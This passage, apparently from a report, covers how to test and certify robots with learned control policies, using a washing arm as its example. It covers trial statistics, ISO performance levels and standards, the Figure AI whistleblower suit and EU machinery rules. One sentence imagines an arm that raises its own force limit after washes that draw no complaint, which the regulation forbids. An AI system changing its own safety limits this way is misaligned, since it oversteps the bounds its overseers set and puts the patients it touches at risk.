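A learned policy's movements depend on camera images and force readings, so the tester has no fixed list of points to check. A wet sleeve, a cough or a change in the light may lead to a movement that never occurred in the tests. Retraining the policy to wash elbows better may also change how it washes wrists. A few contact measurements can still show whether the fixed stop works, but they reveal little about how often the stop will be needed.

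To estimate how often the policy does harm, testers need many trials. Let $p$ be the probability of harm in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through $n$ of them without harm is

$(1-p)^n$

The testers then look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would be surprising. By convention, that means a probability of 5 percent:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$

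For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$p \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

If a robot causes no harm in 300 trials, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate of harm is below about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of trials. The confidence level means that a robot with a rate of 1 percent or more would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 1 percent.

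| Trials without harm | Highest rate not ruled out at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

(The value for ten trials comes from the exact formula, since the approximation is poor for so few.)

By this standard, the robot results in the earlier sections are weak evidence of safety. Bresa completed ten runs on a real arm without a violation, but that result is compatible with a violation rate of one in four.

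The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If harmful events occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and setting this to 5 percent gives $T \approx 3/\lambda$. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the testers need about three million hours without an event. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a thousand robots would take about four months. A single harmful event would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

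### What counts as a trial

Even those numbers are optimistic, because real trials are rarely independent. If harm depends mostly on a person's skin, a test of thirty strokes on each of ten volunteers is closer to ten trials than to 300. It might easily miss a problem that affects one patient in ten.

The testers also have to notice the harm. If they detect only one injury in ten, 300 trials with no recorded injury rule out only injury rates above about 10 percent. The trials must also resemble real use. Three million simulated hours with a manikin's skin don't establish how often the robot would injure people.

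Strictly speaking, evidence about a policy has to be collected again after each update, so there is never more than a day of evidence about the current version of an arm that retrains every night. Older evidence may still be relevant after a small update, but someone has to show why.

The best way to find faults quickly is to make the trials harder, for example by loosening the washcloth, stiffening the manikin's wrist or jerking its arm in the middle of a stroke. These trials don't give a rate of harm unless testers also know how often such situations arise with real patients. Testers can also count forces above 15 N instead of injuries. Such forces are more frequent than injuries, so fewer trials are needed, and measuring them on a manikin hurts nobody. However, the count misses any harm that occurs below 15 N.

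### Performance level d

Engineers calculate an emergency stop's reliability from its parts and design, rather than running it for three million hours before it is sold. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for this, has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure is at least one in ten million but less than one in a million per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to work, as when a relay welds shut and can't cut power to the motors.

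The calculation uses the expected lifetimes of the components, whether the system has one channel or two, how many faults it detects by itself, and how likely a single cause is to disable both channels. The standard also requires careful procedures for writing and checking software, because programming errors don't occur at random as failures of worn relays do.

Earlier editions of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 generally required safety-related control functions to meet performance level d and tolerate single faults. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition gives each function its own default level. An emergency stop needs only level c, while a protective stop and the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, need level d. Designers may choose a different level if they do a more thorough risk assessment.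 The new edition also adds a class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, for which level b is usually enough.

A performance level describes how reliably the control system carries out its function, not whether the function is the right one. For example, a level d stop set to trigger at 250 N would still allow a painful force of 200 N.

The difference matters most when the function is a learned judgement. Suppose a network on the washing arm identifies the body part and selects the force limit, but mistakes a wrist for an upper arm in one wash out of 100. At two washes an hour, that is 0.02 mistakes per hour, 20,000 times the upper bound for level d. The computer may still meet level d, because none of its parts has failed.

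Performance levels are still useful for a robot with a learned policy, because they reduce what testing has to show about the policy. Suppose about 3,000 hours of testing without an incident support the claim that the policy presses too hard less than once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that the independent stop fails dangerously once in a million hours, and that a daily check reveals any failure. After a failure, the stop is out of action for 12 hours on average, which is 0.0012 percent of its working life. About once in 83 million hours, the policy would press too hard while the stop was broken.

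Testing the policy alone could not come close to showing that result. The result holds only if the two failures are independent. It also covers only harm that the stop can detect, so cuts from the clip at 15 N would be as frequent as before.

### AI inside a safety function

In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical report on this problem, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. A network that determines when the robot must stop is part of the safety function, while one that selects washing strokes is outside it as long as a separate system can contain whatever the network does.

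The report also sorts AI technologies by how well existing methods can check them. Some are simple enough for the ordinary functional safety standards. Others need additional methods, such as tests chosen to cover the conditions of use and monitoring during operation. For the rest, nobody yet has an adequate method. The report offers guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a robot against it. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include them.

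Mint describes a safety system from the chip designer Nvidia that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops a humanoid robot when conditions aren't safe. If that decision depends on learned perception, perception errors matter as much as the chip's reliability, but a performance level covers only the chip.

### Which standard covers which robot

Standards divide robots by where people use them and for what, so two identical arms can fall under different rules.

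| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installations | Current edition published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a revision at the final draft stage by June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that have to keep their balance | In development, expected in May 2028 |

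Like the first part of ISO 10218, the second part excludes medical and healthcare robots. Its scope also excludes aids for people with physical impairments, lifting or transporting people, consumer products, and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). A washing arm is therefore outside the standard in both private homes and hospitals.

On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards. According to IBF Solutions, a robot built to these standards is now presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Hartmann and colleagues described the new first part as an international document without its predecessor's formal European link, but the listing now provides that link. However, the listing is under the old Machinery Directive, which ends in January 2027, so manufacturers will probably need a new listing to keep the presumption.

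ISO 13482 is a closer match for care robots. According to ISO, the revised edition covers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the standard as not intended for industrial or medical applications. A washing arm sold as a household aid might come under the standard, while the same arm sold to treat patients or compensate for a disability might count as a medical device. The manufacturer's description of the intended use can decide which rules apply, even when the physical contact is the same.

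ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover any industrial mobile robot that falls over when it loses power, whether it has two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The experts writing it chose this scope after finding it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, told ZDNet Korea. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it.

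Three years is quick for a standard but slow compared with the industry. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. The new standard covers industrial robots, so it will not settle how to test humanoids in homes.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

While a standard is pending, companies have more discretion over which tests to run and how to act on the results. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a US maker of humanoids, involves a dispute over such decisions. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claims that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because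 it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

Gruendel alleges that he warned top executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to OODAloop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* also reports allegations that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch (about 6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors and completing a major funding round. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial.

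Figure told CNBC at the time that it had fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. None of these reports describes a court ruling on the claims.

An independent laboratory could test the allegation about skulls by having the robot hit a measuring device at the highest speed it can reach near people, with a spring that stands in for the skull, and publishing the force. The damaged door would be much weaker evidence, because a sharp edge can mark steel with far less force than a blunt one.

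### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation sets general requirements, and standards set the contact limits in newtons.

Several of its requirements would affect the washing arm if the arm counts as machinery and not only as a medical device. Accessible parts must have no sharp edges likely to cause injury, as far as their purpose allows, so the metal clip would need rounding regardless of the force limit. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This rules out an arm that raises its own force limit after each wash that draws no complaint.

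A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its risk assessment must cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from how the behaviour is meant to develop. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the system must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

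Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess six categories. One is safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, though the independent body then assesses only those systems.

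The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a model may qualify even if its parameters never change after delivery, provided that training enabled it to respond flexibly to new inputs. A narrower reading covers only systems that keep learning in use. The Regulation's references to a learning phase and to the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour seem to fit the narrower reading better, but they don't settle the question. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it benefits from a broad definition.

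The answer affects the washing arm as follows:

| Design | Independent assessment of the learned part |
|---|---|
| A learned policy chooses the strokes, and a fixed stop provides the protection | Not required under these two categories |
| A network frozen before delivery decides when to stop | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| A network that keeps learning decides when to stop | Required |

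Several industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the independent assessments until at least 24 months after it had clarified the rules. ETUC, the European trade-union confederation, opposed any postponement. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, ETUC considered independent assessment crucial because a machine that relies on AI for safety is high-risk. By March 2026, the associations had dropped their request to postpone the assessments without giving a reason and were asking only for more time on cybersecurity.

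### The July 2026 amendment

A machine with an AI safety component would have been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards under the Machinery Regulation cover high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on the relevant standards under the AI Act.

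Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The criticism is partly right, because nobody yet knows how strict the new requirements will be. But the same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery under that Act would not have brought the protections sooner.

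EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the existing safety requirements also continue to apply. From January 2027, a manufacturer whose robot continues to learn when it should stop will need approval from an independent body, even though the detailed AI requirements may still be more than a year away. A manufacturer that uses a fixed safety function to stop the robot can rely on established methods for that function, but has to show by risk assessment and testing that it covers the harm the learned policy could do.
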